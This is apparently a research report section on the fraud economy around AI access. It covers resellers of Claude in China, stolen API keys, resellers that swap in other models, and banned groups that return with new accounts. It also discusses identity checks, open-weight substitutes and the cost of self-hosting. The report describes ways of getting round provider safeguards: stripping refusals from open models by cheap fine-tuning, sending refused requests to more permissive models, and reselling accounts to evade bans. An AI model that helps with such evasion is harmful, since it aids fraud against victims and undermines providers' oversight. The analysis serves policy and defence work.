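*How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) describes the busiest part of this market, which serves Chinese users to whom Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. Developers there call a reseller's service a "transfer station", and researchers also call it a "relay" or "shadow API". The customer sends a request to the reseller's server, which passes it to Anthropic through one of the reseller's accounts and sends back the answer, so Anthropic sees only the reseller. The customers include students, professors and programmers, most of whom have nothing to do with crime.

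Few resellers run the whole business themselves. They buy from people who register accounts in bulk and from others who supply phone numbers or payment cards. When a provider bans a reseller's accounts, these suppliers keep trading, and Qian says they can help set up a replacement "within hours". She bases this estimate on informal conversations and desk research, not on measurements.

Qian puts the usual price at 70–90% below the official one. *Free tokens for sale*, a study by Okta, which sells sign-in software, found more than half a dozen services advertised on criminal forums and messaging platforms. One charged 5–15% of the official price and openly said it used accounts with free promotional credit. Other resellers split a flat-rate subscription among several customers. Stolen credit cards are another source of the discount, according to Matt Lenhard's investigation *An Inside Look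 at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*, which Willison (2026) summarised in a blog post.

Resellers may also make money by selling their customers' conversations, though Qian couldn't establish how common this is. A fraud group that used such a service would give a stranger a record of its victims and methods.

The criminal-forum services look small. One had 872 active users, which Okta could see because of a configuration mistake, and another had fewer than 1,000. But the supply of software for repackaging access is growing quickly. In *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) found 513 public projects that turn free access to AI services into an API for other programs, 93% of them created in 2026. Of the 62 AI services whose terms they could read, 58 forbade at least one of the practices involved. Neither study identifies a fraud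 group among the users.

Stolen API keys are another source of access. A key works like a password that software sends with each request, so whoever holds it can use the account while the owner pays. SC Media's *AI coding assistants twice as likely to leak secrets* (2026) reports that leaks of keys and other credentials for AI services rose 81% in 2025. Owners are often slow to cancel leaked credentials. GitGuardian (2026), which sells software for finding them, reports that 64% of the valid credentials it found in 2022, including those for services other than AI, still worked in 2026.

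The owners can face large bills. Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* mentions losses of nearly US$1 million at one organisation and US$600,000 at another, and a US$25,000 bill for a software architect. Microsoft has sued people it accused of trading in stolen access to its AI services.

### What the buyer gets

A reseller's customer can't see which model produced an answer. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 unofficial services through code published with academic papers. They tested three in depth, using 24 connections that each claimed to lead to a particular model. Eleven (46%) failed a test that recognises a model by its characteristic answers, and three more differed substantially from the official version. On a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google's API but about 37% through the resellers.

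In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran a newer test on 20 resellers of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, putting the same knowledge questions to each reseller and to the official API. Seven of the ten cheaper services behaved differently from the official version of at least one model, compared with two of the ten that charged the official price or more. The difference between the two groups could be chance (p = 0.07). A different answer also doesn't prove that the reseller swapped the model, since the reseller may have changed the instructions or settings. When Wu and colleagues repeated the test 11 to 18 days later, the result changed for 7 of 35 combinations of service and model.

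The advertised discount can also be misleading. Providers charge by the token, a short piece of text, and five of the 20 services reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens per request than the official API did. Wu and colleagues confirmed that customers paid for the extra tokens at one of these services. If a reseller charges a tenth of the official price per token, a 1,000-token request costs about half the official price when 4,200 tokens are added, and about six times the official price when 60,000 are added.

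Some sellers of AI access cheat or steal from their customers. Okta's researchers found one offering an AI video account for US$40, with a false promise that a paid membership would follow the free trial. A criminal forum had already banned the seller for cheating customers. Anthropic describes a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that sold cheap "Claude" access but supplied another model. Its software also stole customers' real Anthropic logins, which the group sold to other resellers.

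A fraud group might never notice that a reseller had swapped in a weaker model. Hard medical questions expose a weak model, but it can probably still write an affectionate message in Portuguese. Unreliable service would be a bigger nuisance. Of the 17 services that Zhang and colleagues identified, four had closed by the time they published, and 15 had no identifiable owner whom a customer could pursue for a refund. Wu and colleagues excluded services that accept only cryptocurrency or have no English interface, so the resellers a scam compound would use could be better or worse than those they tested.

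### Who came back, and how quickly

Anthropic's September 2026 report has the best evidence on whether banned groups return, but only one of the relevant cases involves an organised fraud group. That group, the dating-app studio GTG-15001, was buying accounts from Chinese resellers before Anthropic acted against it. Anthropic hasn't said what the studio did after the bans, so the case doesn't show whether it returned.

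A second case involves suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group that steals companies' data and demands payment to keep it private. One attacker used a stolen API key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. This was extortion rather than a scam, although one affiliate was also using Claude to build a shop for stolen payment cards. A fraud group could use a stolen key in the same way, and three weeks would cover a good part of a romance-baiting courtship. An identity check on the account wouldn't have stopped the attacker, because the account belonged to a legitimate customer.

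The clearest case of a banned group returning involved a platform that gave virologists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Anthropic banned the associated accounts in May 2026 and worked with partners to take down the networks that had carried the traffic. The operator regained access within days. Within weeks it was developing the platform using consumer subscriptions under new identities, while its customers still reached Claude through other companies. The operator also began sending more permissive models the requests that Claude would refuse.

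This wasn't fraud either, and the operator had technical skills that many fraud groups lack. But a junior scammer who pastes messages into a free chatbot can return by opening one new account, without rebuilding a platform.

Anthropic also describes AI companies training their own models on Claude's outputs. It says operators affiliated with Alibaba used nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts and quickly moved to a second pool when Anthropic banned the first. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, which suggests that different organisations were renting access from the same networks. Few fraud groups have Alibaba's money, but they may not need it if they can rent access too.

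In another of these cases, the safeguards did hinder the user. The Chinese company Zhipu tried to copy the cybersecurity skills of Claude Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, but gave up because the safeguards made the results so much worse. Its employees switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they thought those models had weaker safeguards.

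A fraud group would be harder to deter in this way. Fable's extra safeguards screen for dangerous cybersecurity and biology requests, not for the love letters used in romance scams, which many other models can also write.

Google has also seen hackers pool accounts and automate sign-ups so that individual bans matter less. Its detailed examples involve suspected Chinese state-linked groups. Together, the cases show that a banned group can return quickly, but not how often this happens. Providers notice the groups that come back and say much less about those that gave up or went elsewhere.

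### The price of a short-lived account

Even a group that always returns may lose money and working time to each ban. For example, it might spend US$40 on a replacement account and lose two hours of a worker's 12-hour shift to switching (the price and the switching time are invented).

| Time until the provider closes each account | Cost per worker per day | Working time lost |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | US$1.33 | 0.6% |
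| 7 days | US$5.71 | 2.4% |
| 1 day | US$40 | 17% |

Daily bans could persuade a manager to stop using the model, especially in a compound where coerced labour is cheap, but monthly bans would hardly matter. Speed of detection therefore matters far more than the total number of bans. Resellers weaken the effect of frequent bans because they absorb the interruptions and spread the cost over all their customers.

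### What providers ask for

Anthropic began asking some Claude users for identity documents in April 2026. An individual must show a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic doesn't accept scans, screenshots or digital IDs. An organisation must give its legal name, address and registration number, and the person acting for it must show photo ID. Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID* reports that a privacy policy in force since July 2026 covers these checks for the Free, Pro and Max consumer plans.

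Most users never face an identity check. Signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country can trigger one, and users who then don't verify their identity lose their accounts. But Qian writes that she can still use Claude from mainland China without triggering a check.

In 2025, OpenAI introduced a different check for organisations that want to use its most advanced models through the API. Singh reports in India's *Business Standard* that the company required a government ID from a supported country and allowed each ID to verify only one organisation every 90 days. Some organisations didn't qualify. OpenAI now warns customers that approval for one product may not give them access to another. The 90-day rule hinders mass registration by limiting each ID to about four organisations a year, but it wouldn't have affected the compound workers who used free ChatGPT accounts.

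Google's documented requirement for new customers is a payment card rather than a passport. Okta notes that new Google Cloud customers must register a card even to receive free credit. When Consumer Reports tested six of the main voice-cloning services in March 2025, four required no more than a name or email address to open an account. Any consent checks the services had concerned the person whose voice would be cloned and didn't establish who the customer was.

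### Check everyone, or only the suspects?

A provider can check every customer's identity at sign-up or check only those whose accounts later look suspicious. The earlier example of a service with 5 million accounts, 50 of them fraudulent, shows how much this choice matters. Suppose the provider's screening flags all 50 along with 5,000 honest accounts. Suppose also that 5% of honest people can't or won't complete an identity check, and 40% of the fraudsters pass with someone else's identity.

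| Policy | Honest accounts lost | Fraudulent accounts stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Check everyone at sign-up | about 250,000 | 30 |
| Check only flagged accounts | 250 | 30 |
| Ban every flagged account | 5,000 | 50 |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate the appeal of checking identity only when an account looks suspicious. Wrongly flagged customers can clear themselves, and nobody else has to be checked. However, the screening has to detect the fraudster first, and by then the fraudster may have finished with the account and may already have another.

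An identity check at sign-up makes every new account more expensive, including accounts that would never set off an alarm, so it should hurt people who sell accounts in bulk the most. Okta logged more than 105,000 apparently automated attempts to register with one AI video company between June 2023 and July 2026. Requiring a passport would have made such a campaign far more expensive.

It would be much less of a problem for a group that needs a hundred accounts. Qian reports that agents recruit people in poorer countries to complete identity checks in person. As a guide to prices, she cites Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project that identifies people by their irises. Verified scans sold on the black market for less than US$30. At that price, a hundred identities would cost under US$3,000. The document and face would both be genuine, so better detection of forgery kits wouldn't help.

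Some criminals get through identity checks without paying. Anthropic found a group that tricked people into completing real identity checks and then took over their verified sessions. The group targeted other online services, not AI providers. Scam compounds also commonly confiscate their workers' passports, so they may already have both the documents and the people whose faces match them. A successful check could then give the provider a trafficking victim's name instead of a manager's.

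And verifying a reseller doesn't identify the strangers who use its account.

### The law

The United States has no general law that makes AI providers verify their users. The closest attempt was a rule the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024. It would have required American cloud companies to verify foreign customers, make their foreign resellers do the same, and report foreign customers who trained powerful AI models. The rule covered companies that rent out computing infrastructure on which customers run their own software. It was therefore more relevant to groups that rent servers to run a model themselves than to people who use a chatbot or call a hosted model, who might not have counted as customers under the rule.

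In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposed rule's AI-reporting requirements. A 2021 order still supported the identity checks, but the department hadn't issued a final rule more than a year after public comments closed in April 2024. American providers' checks are therefore largely a matter of company policy.

The EU's AI Act contains no general duty to identify a model's users either. The Digital Services Act requires online marketplaces to collect identity details from their traders, but a chatbot isn't a marketplace.

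China has the strictest rules on identity checks. Since January 2023, it has required providers of "deep synthesis", which covers AI-generated text, images, sound and video, to verify users' real identities, for example through a phone or identity-card number. Providers of tools that alter faces or voices must also tell customers to get consent from the person shown or heard.

These rules may help explain why compound managers told workers to avoid Chinese models, since a registered account would make it easier for the Chinese police to connect a conversation with a person. The insiders mentioned only government surveillance, not registration, so this link is a guess. If it is right, identity checks can deter a group that could pass them but fears who might receive the data. But they evidently did not deter the Jiaozhou gang, which registered accounts on Chinese apps with stolen identities.

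### What happened with banks and SIM cards

Banks have had to verify their customers for decades, and fraudsters still use bank accounts. UK Finance, the British banking industry's trade body, reported that people tricked into making bank transfers lost about £450 million in 2024. Most of the money went into accounts at regulated institutions, which have to carry out these checks. Fraudsters get round the checks with mule accounts, whose verified owners rent them out, sell them or are tricked by fake job offers into letting fraudsters use them.

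Identity checks give police leads. In a 2023 operation, Europol and its partners identified 10,759 money mules and 474 recruiters, and police arrested 1,013 people. Mules are much easier to find than the managers who hire them. Nobody knows how much fraud there would be if anyone could open a bank account anonymously, so continued losses don't prove that the checks failed.

Checks by intermediaries have a worse record. For *Global Shell Games* (2012), Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as customers and asked more than 3,700 company-formation firms in 182 countries to set up a company that couldn't be traced to its owner. International standards called for identity checks, but in 48% of the replies the firm didn't ask for proper identification, and in 22% it didn't ask for any. A rule that AI resellers must check their customers would face the same problem unless somebody tested whether resellers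 obeyed it.

SIM-card registration is a closer match for cheap AI accounts. Many governments require people to show identification when they buy a prepaid SIM, partly to make anonymous crime harder. In *Mandatory Registration of Prepaid SIM Cards* (2016), the GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, found no empirical evidence that this directly reduced crime. Mexico introduced registration in 2009 and repealed it three years later, after an assessment concluded that it hadn't helped to prevent or investigate the crimes it targeted. The operators have an interest in this debate because they pay much of the cost of registration. But the Philippines had similar trouble after it passed a registration law in 2022. The following year, government investigators told senators that they had registered a SIM with a picture of a monkey.

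SIM registration also matters directly to AI providers because some use phone numbers to screen new customers. Qian found that account merchants buy access to foreign numbers from specialist platforms.

If anything, these comparisons overstate how well KYC would work for AI. A fraudster who steals by bank transfer needs an account to receive the money, so the bank's identity check can obstruct the theft itself. But they can do without ChatGPT or use another model.

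### Objections, and some answers

The most common complaint is about privacy. TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* describes users' fears that Anthropic would keep their documents or use them for other purposes. Anthropic replies that it doesn't train models on the data and that its contractor, Persona, holds the images. Anthropic's staff can view the images when necessary, for instance to review an appeal.

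Those promises limit what the companies may do, but they can't rule out a theft. *OpenAI Non-Announcement*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, complained that a verification partner could go bankrupt or be hacked, leaving customers with little recourse. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord disclosed that a breach at a contractor might have exposed the ID photographs of about 70,000 users. Document forgers want such pictures, so a leak from an AI provider's contractor could help fraudsters open bank accounts.

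Qian makes a related argument about the people whom agents pay to pass identity checks. Once a trader has someone's face and documents, the trader can resell them for use in a fraudulent loan or bank account, and that person may get the blame. Stricter checks at AI companies could therefore increase fraud elsewhere, though no study has measured whether they do.

Some honest people can't pass an identity check. In 2022 the World Bank estimated that about 850 million people had no official proof of identity, and others have documents from countries that a provider doesn't support. OpenAI also says that verification doesn't guarantee access. In *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI*, another forum post, a long-standing customer says OpenAI confirmed their ID and then refused access without giving a reason, though this is only one person's account.

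A provider can reduce these harms by asking for more proof of identity only as the potential damage grows. Someone translating a few letters might need an email address, while a business sending 100,000 messages a day or cloning voices would have to identify itself. This approach can work against automated fraud such as the dating-app studio's, if the provider can link the studio's many small accounts. It would probably miss a compound where each worker uses one free account at an ordinary pace.

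Okta suggests that providers could hinder bulk registration without collecting passports by requiring a passkey, a login credential tied to a physical device. Bots can't easily produce passkeys in large numbers. Okta has seen none in the sign-up fraud it tracks, but it sells the technology, and criminals have little reason to use passkeys while easier targets remain. It accepts that a passkey wouldn't stop a determined person from opening an account.

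Another answer is to make resellers pay for the harm their customers do. British banks already work under a version of this rule. Since October 2024, the sending and receiving banks have had to share the cost of reimbursing most victims of transfer fraud, so a bank that accepts money mules as customers loses money. AI resellers would be harder to hold liable because they are difficult to find; most of those that Zhang and colleagues studied were anonymous.

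The companies around the resellers are easier to find. They include the cloud platforms that hand out free credit, the firms that keep resellers' websites online, and the authorised partners through which the virologists still reached Claude. Their response is largely voluntary at present. After Okta reported one criminal reseller, the internet company Cloudflare put a phishing warning in front of its main site, but by mid-July 2026 Cloudflare had declined to act against a second address the service used.

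## How good a substitute are open-weight models?

Open-weight models are good enough for most of what fraud workers ask ChatGPT to do, which is translate messages, write in character and suggest replies. In December 2026 the best of them was about three months behind the leading hosted models on one broad index. Models small enough to run on a single gaming graphics card now score higher than the version of GPT-4 built into some scam software. A group that lost all its hosted accounts could therefore keep most of its writing help. But the evidence that fraud groups could switch to running their own models is much stronger than the evidence that they have.

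### What a group gains and what it takes on

A group that runs a model on its own computers escapes AI providers' monitoring and bans, and it doesn't have to trust a reseller with its conversations. The model also stays the same until the group replaces it, so a provider's update can't break a script that works.

The group can also remove the model's refusals, which Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) lists among the dangers of open release. As early as 2023, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish removed them from Meta's largest open model of the time for less than US$200 (*LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*). Many frauds wouldn't need this step. The open-weight Kimi K3 played the seller in Squire's furniture test almost every time.

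But the group needs hardware to run an open-weight model. The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026) gives that model's size as 2.8 trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte each, the parameters would take up 1.4 terabytes, about the combined memory of ten H200 data-centre cards, which have 141 gigabytes each. A model with 35 billion parameters, compressed the same way, needs about 18 gigabytes and fits on a high-end gaming card.

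The group also needs somebody to install the model, connect it to the workers' chat software and fix it when it fails during a night shift. A large compound already employs technical staff, but a six-person cell may not. The logs are stored on the group's own machines, where police can find them in a raid.

A group that uses open-weight models through a paid hosting company may not need its own hardware or engineer, but the host can read its requests and close its account, much as OpenAI could. The model developer's own service may even pass the group's requests to a provider it was trying to avoid, such as one that had banned it. Anthropic found that Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, had silently passed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days. DeepSeek did the same with requests from some users of coding tools.

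### Three months behind, or eight

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured each open-weight model's lag as the number of days since a public proprietary model first reached the same score on an index that combines many tests. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because no better open-weight model had appeared. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

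Other measurements give a wider gap. Epoch AI, a research group, found that open-weight models lagged hosted ones by an average of four months in the period from January to May 2026. It counted an open-weight model as caught up unless the older hosted model was significantly better. When it required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the lag grew to six months. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in May, although DeepSeek's own results suggested about two.

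Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. CAISI included some private tests, so developers couldn't tune their models to them. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lagged by 8–10 months on private tests but only 4–6 on public ones. The true gap is therefore probably wider than Raschka's 93 days. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found open-weight models four to five months behind on narrow hacking tasks.

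None of these tests measures charm. CAISI's cover hacking, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. A lag in months also matters only if fraud needs the newest models, and the models that scammers have actually used were much weaker. Epoch AI's index makes it possible to compare some of them:

| Model | Score | Connection with fraud |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 126.0 | A version of GPT-4 ran KT's role-play chatbot |
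| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 129.4 | GPT-4o helped win trust in the WhatsApp trial |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 142.0 | Also used in the WhatsApp trial |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash, 35 billion parameters (February 2026) | 144.9 | Small enough for one gaming card if compressed |
| Kimi K2.6, open-weight (April 2026) | 151.6 | Needs a server |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 158.2 | Among the best hosted models that month |

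The small Qwen model scores clearly above GPT-4o and about level with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, as their margins of error overlap. Epoch AI scored a hosted copy, and compressing a model to fit a consumer graphics card usually reduces its quality somewhat. Still, the result is consistent with Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which reported in August 2025 that models able to run on such cards trail the best models by a year or less.

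The larger open-weight models have also overtaken the models used in the best-documented fraud. On Raschka's index, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Ergo score higher than any model that was publicly available in April 2026, when the dating-app studio was running its personas on Claude. If chatting to lonely people takes a fixed level of skill, providers permanently lose control of that task once a downloadable model reaches that level. They keep a lead only in tasks where the newest models still do noticeably better.

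### Translation, chat, suggestions and pictures

Translation is the easiest task to move to open-weight models. In 2022 Meta released *No Language Left Behind*, a set of translation models for 200 languages. They cover Kinyarwanda, Haitian Creole, Georgian and Kurdish, all of which scammers have used on victims. The 3.3-billion-parameter version takes up less than 7 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. But it translates only about one sentence at a time, and a scammer can't tell it to sound like an American attorney.

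Newer small models translate better. In January 2026 Google released TranslateGemma, a family of open-weight translation models. On an automatic measure of errors, the 12-billion-parameter version beat Gemma 3, a general Google model more than twice its size. That comparison doesn't include ChatGPT, and automatic scores measure accuracy more than tenderness. A clumsy phrase may do little harm when the sender claims to be a foreigner, but it matters more when a group poses as a New York law firm.

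Persona chat is harder to judge. A model has to recall what it said last week, keep its invented life story consistent and reply in the right tone. The WhatsApp trial by Gressel and colleagues gives some reason to think a small model could manage this. The trial's software kept people's trust for a week using two models, and a 35-billion-parameter model now equals or beats both on general tests. But those tests measure correct answers, and a small model that does well in mathematics could still be dull to talk to.

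Persuasion research also suggests that open-weight models can be good substitutes. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. An open-weight model with only 8 billion parameters became about as persuasive as GPT-4o after extra training for persuasion, which shows that size isn't decisive in changing an opinion. But the conversations were short and about politics, so the study doesn't show how well a small model would keep up a romance scam for two months.

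The dating-app studio had Claude available but used a small model, which Anthropic calls weaker, to suggest replies. The gig workers could skip a bad suggestion, so quality mattered less than speed and price. Anthropic doesn't name the model or say whether the studio ran it itself.

The text benchmarks don't measure how well models edit pictures. A fake profile needs the same face at the beach, in a restaurant and at the office, which used to be difficult for image models. In June 2025 the German company Black Forest Labs released FLUX.1 Kontext [dev], a 12-billion-parameter editing model that was built partly to keep faces consistent across pictures and runs on consumer hardware. Losing the model that edited its profile pictures would probably only have inconvenienced the studio. Fraudsters already use downloadable voice models and face-swapping tools.

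The gap between open-weight and proprietary models matters more for writing the software behind the business than for talking to victims. The studio used Claude for both. On CAISI's private test of moving software from one programming language to another, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 44%. On a well-known public coding test, they scored 81% and 74%. Later models have narrowed the gap. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) judges GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding jobs for which companies had been paying Anthropic. A ban would slow a studio that was still writing its apps more than one that had finished them.

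### What would 2.36 million messages cost?

The studio's two weeks in April are a useful test of whether running your own model is cheaper than paying a provider. Suppose Claude wrote all 2.36 million messages, and for each one it read 2,000 tokens of instructions shared by every persona and 1,000 tokens about the particular persona and the recent chat, then wrote 50 tokens. Providers charge much less for text that the model has just processed, such as the shared instructions.

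At the list prices that OpenAI charges for GPT-6 Astra, the sum is:

- Shared instructions: 4.72 billion tokens at US$1 per million = US$4,720
- Persona and recent chat: 2.36 billion tokens at US$10 per million = US$23,600
- Replies: 118 million tokens at US$50 per million = US$5,900
- Total: US$34,220, or about 1.5 cents a message

The table applies the same method to cheaper models, using OpenAI's prices and the DeepSeek prices that CAISI published. It leaves out small charges for storing the instructions, and the cost of any hidden reasoning, which providers bill as output. For the self-run model, it assumes four rented data-centre cards at US$3 an hour each and an engineer at US$100 a day. Typing this many messages by hand would take 234 people, at 720 messages a day each. The table assumes that a captive worker costs the group US$10 a day in food, space and guards, and that a hired worker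 costs US$30. The last column assumes that the model rereads ten times as much chat before each reply, and that the self-run model uses sixteen rented cards instead of four.

| Who writes the messages | 1,000 tokens of chat | 10,000 tokens of chat |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | US$34,200 | US$246,600 |
| GPT-6 Sol | US$6,800 | US$49,300 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, hosted | US$4,600 | US$41,500 |
| GPT-6 Luna | US$340 | US$2,500 |
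| Small self-run model | US$5,400 | US$17,500 |
| 234 captive workers | US$32,800 | US$32,800 |
| 234 hired workers | US$98,300 | US$98,300 |

Most of these comparisons depend on how much chat history the model rereads. With short histories, only Astra costs as much as captive labour. With long ones, hosted DeepSeek does too, and Astra costs more than twice as much as hired staff. A group can keep histories short by having software summarise them, as in the WhatsApp trial. Discounts for repeated text also reduce the cost. Anthropic charges US$0.20 per million tokens of repeated text on Claude Opus 5.5, a twentieth of the normal rate.

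With short histories, hosted DeepSeek would be cheaper than any worker who costs more than US$1.40 a day. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that trafficked workers were cheaper than an API, and at Astra's price that could still be true. It seems unlikely for the cheaper models, unless managers think those models write badly enough to lose victims. Replacing the typists also doesn't remove every worker, since the studio still needed people for video calls.

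Whether the model is hosted or self-run affects the cost much less. Hosted DeepSeek and the rented cards differ by about US$800 over two weeks, well within the margin of error of the assumptions. Rented cards cost the same when idle, so a smaller group would spend less on a hosted service. At a tenth of the volume, DeepSeek would cost about US$460, while one card and the engineer would cost US$2,400.

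Luna, a closed model from OpenAI, is the cheapest option, though it may also produce the weakest writing. If resellers sold Astra at the 70–90% discount that Qian found for Claude, its cost would fall to between US$3,400 and US$10,300. So price alone gives a fraud group little reason to leave hosted models. It would run its own model mainly to escape bans or to keep its conversations away from investigators.

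### Could switch, has switched

The clearest evidence that people turn to open-weight models after a refusal comes from a propaganda campaign. In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user associated with Chinese law enforcement asked for a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, the Japanese politician who soon became prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, according to OpenAI, the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

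The user's other reports described a large operation that relied mostly on locally run models, especially Chinese ones. Teams in the user's province had supposedly experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. OpenAI couldn't confirm this, and it doesn't know which model, if any, replaced ChatGPT in the Takaichi campaign. The refusal didn't stop the campaign, but the campaign didn't achieve much. None of its YouTube videos that OpenAI found had more than four views.

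OpenAI could see the whole operation because the same user kept returning to ChatGPT to edit reports, despite apparently having access to other models. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two more groups from China that used ChatGPT to write social media posts attacking American technology policy. They had to use VPNs to reach it, and could have downloaded a Chinese model instead. OpenAI says it can't tell why they didn't. They may have found ChatGPT more convenient or better at English, but it is also possible that other groups did use Chinese models and OpenAI couldn't see them.

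Anthropic has found a similar mix of Claude and a local model in military work. A researcher in China who was using Claude to build targeting software also ran a model on an internal network and connected the software to it. A ban from Claude would leave the local model running, as with the Malian surveillance platform.

The evidence is weaker for fraud groups. 007TG's CloudSeven connects to open-weight models, but these could as easily be hosted copies as models running on a local machine. A group that has moved entirely to its own computers can't appear in providers' reports, and the interviews by Gressel and colleagues ended in 2025, when small models were worse than they are now.

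Judging by the influence operators, fraud groups are more likely to move some of their work to open-weight models than all of it. A group might run its own model for requests that get accounts banned, such as forged legal threats, and keep ChatGPT for translation. The provider would then lose sight of the most incriminating requests first.

### Does open release make hosted safeguards pointless?

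Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, gave this debate its main concept, marginal risk. They argue that the danger of releasing a model is the harm it enables beyond what people could already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. An assessment should also consider existing defences and how easily they can adapt. They reviewed studies of misuse, including phishing and voice-cloning scams, and found that most hadn't made this comparison.

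For romance baiting, the argument favours open release. The scam was profitable before language models existed. Hosted models will write the messages, translation software is widely available, and people banned by providers can buy access from resellers, so a new open-weight model adds little. Banks and messaging platforms can also block payments and accounts regardless of which model wrote the messages.

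Those who take the opposing view point out that nobody can recall a released model. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) argue that for some very capable models the risks of open release may outweigh the benefits, partly because users can remove the safeguards and the developer can't monitor what they do. Anthropic makes a related complaint that when Chinese laboratories train their models on Claude's answers, those models acquire Claude's abilities without its safeguards. Anthropic has an interest in this argument because it sells closed models and competes with those laboratories, but the technical point is sound.

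The two sides can both be right because losing both kinds of model can do more damage than the two separate losses added together. In the invented example from earlier, a worker keeps up 30 conversations with a hosted model, 27 with the best replacement and 10 with no AI. Suppose the replacement is an open-weight model. If all open-weight models vanished, the worker would still have the hosted model and would lose no conversations. If the provider banned the worker, they would switch to the open-weight model and lose three. If both happened, they would lose 20.

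Measured separately, open-weight models appear to add almost no risk because fraudsters can already use hosted models, and the safeguards on hosted models appear to prevent almost no fraud because fraudsters can switch to open-weight ones. Marginal risk therefore has to be measured again when conditions change. If providers became much better at keeping fraudsters out, open-weight models would matter more than they do now, because they would be the main way left to automate the work.

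That could justify caution about future releases, but it is a weak case for trying to withdraw existing chat models. Millions of copies already exist, and people use them for private medical notes, research and languages that commercial services neglect. For fraud, the case for delaying a release is stronger when the model would add abilities that downloadable models don't yet have, such as running a whole scam convincingly from the first message to the last payment. If hosted models gain those abilities first, the lag of three to eight months is roughly how long their safeguards could constrain fraud before a downloadable substitute appeared.

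### What developers and hosts can still do

Developers can leave dangerous material out of a model's training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, did this with text about biological weapons. Their filtered models resisted extended attempts to train the knowledge back in, and were not noticeably worse at unrelated tasks. This works because knowledge about making a pathogen more dangerous is rare and fairly easy to separate from other knowledge. Romance baiting relies on affection, small talk and foreign languages, and a model trained without these would also be bad at legitimate tasks such as translating novels or helping couples.

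Tamper-resistance methods are meant to make a model's refusals survive retraining. Qi, Wei and colleagues re-examined two such methods in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) and found that small changes to the attack could defeat them. Even a perfect method would protect only the refusals a model already has. It could keep a model from writing a fake arrest warrant, but a scammer could still use the model to translate ordinary messages such as "good morning, dear", which it has no reason to refuse.

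Criminals can ignore a licence that forbids fraud. Meta released its 200-language translation models for non-commercial use only, but that condition is unlikely to deter a scam compound. Many of the strongest open-weight models have few conditions anyway, and Epoch AI classes Kimi K2.6, GLM-5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro as unrestricted. Licences that ban fraud are most useful against companies that could lose a brand and ordinary customers. The software firm 007TG is one such company, and is easier to sue than the people who use its tools.

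Hosting firms have more practical power because they can see requests. A company that sells access to Kimi or DeepSeek by the token could run classifiers, investigate accounts and share leads with OpenAI and Anthropic. It would find romance scams as hard to recognise as they do, but it could act on a tip. A company that rents out graphics cards normally sees how heavily they are used, not what the model writes, so it would have to rely on identity checks and complaints.

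Hosting companies have the most control over the largest models, because few fraud groups could run these in their own offices. Small models that can translate and write flirtatious messages fit on the gaming graphics cards that some groups already buy for face-swapping, so these groups can run them without a host.

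## Do criminals say that safeguards get in their way?

Users of cybercrime forums say that safeguards get in their way. Since late 2024 they have complained that ways around a model's refusals are scarce and soon stop working, and that the unrestricted models they can run themselves are worse. But most of these forums serve beginners and small-time operators, and the complaints are about requests that models are supposed to refuse. A fraud group that wants a love letter translated is rarely refused, and it has little reason to discuss its tools in public.

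### Nearly 98,000 threads

Hughes and colleagues have made the fullest study of these complaints. They searched CrimeBB, an archive of underground forums at the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre, for words such as "GPT", "Claude" and "prompt", and found 97,895 threads that began between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and December 2025. Anyone can join these forums, which cover hacking, stolen accounts, video-game cheating, search-engine spam and romance scams.

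The researchers used software to sort the threads by topic and read 3,203 of them closely. They drew 600 of these in random samples and used an AI model to pick the other 2,603. About a fifth of the model's picks were irrelevant. The picks would also have been misleading on their own, because they included too many long debates about programming and missed more common uses of AI. The random samples helped to correct this.

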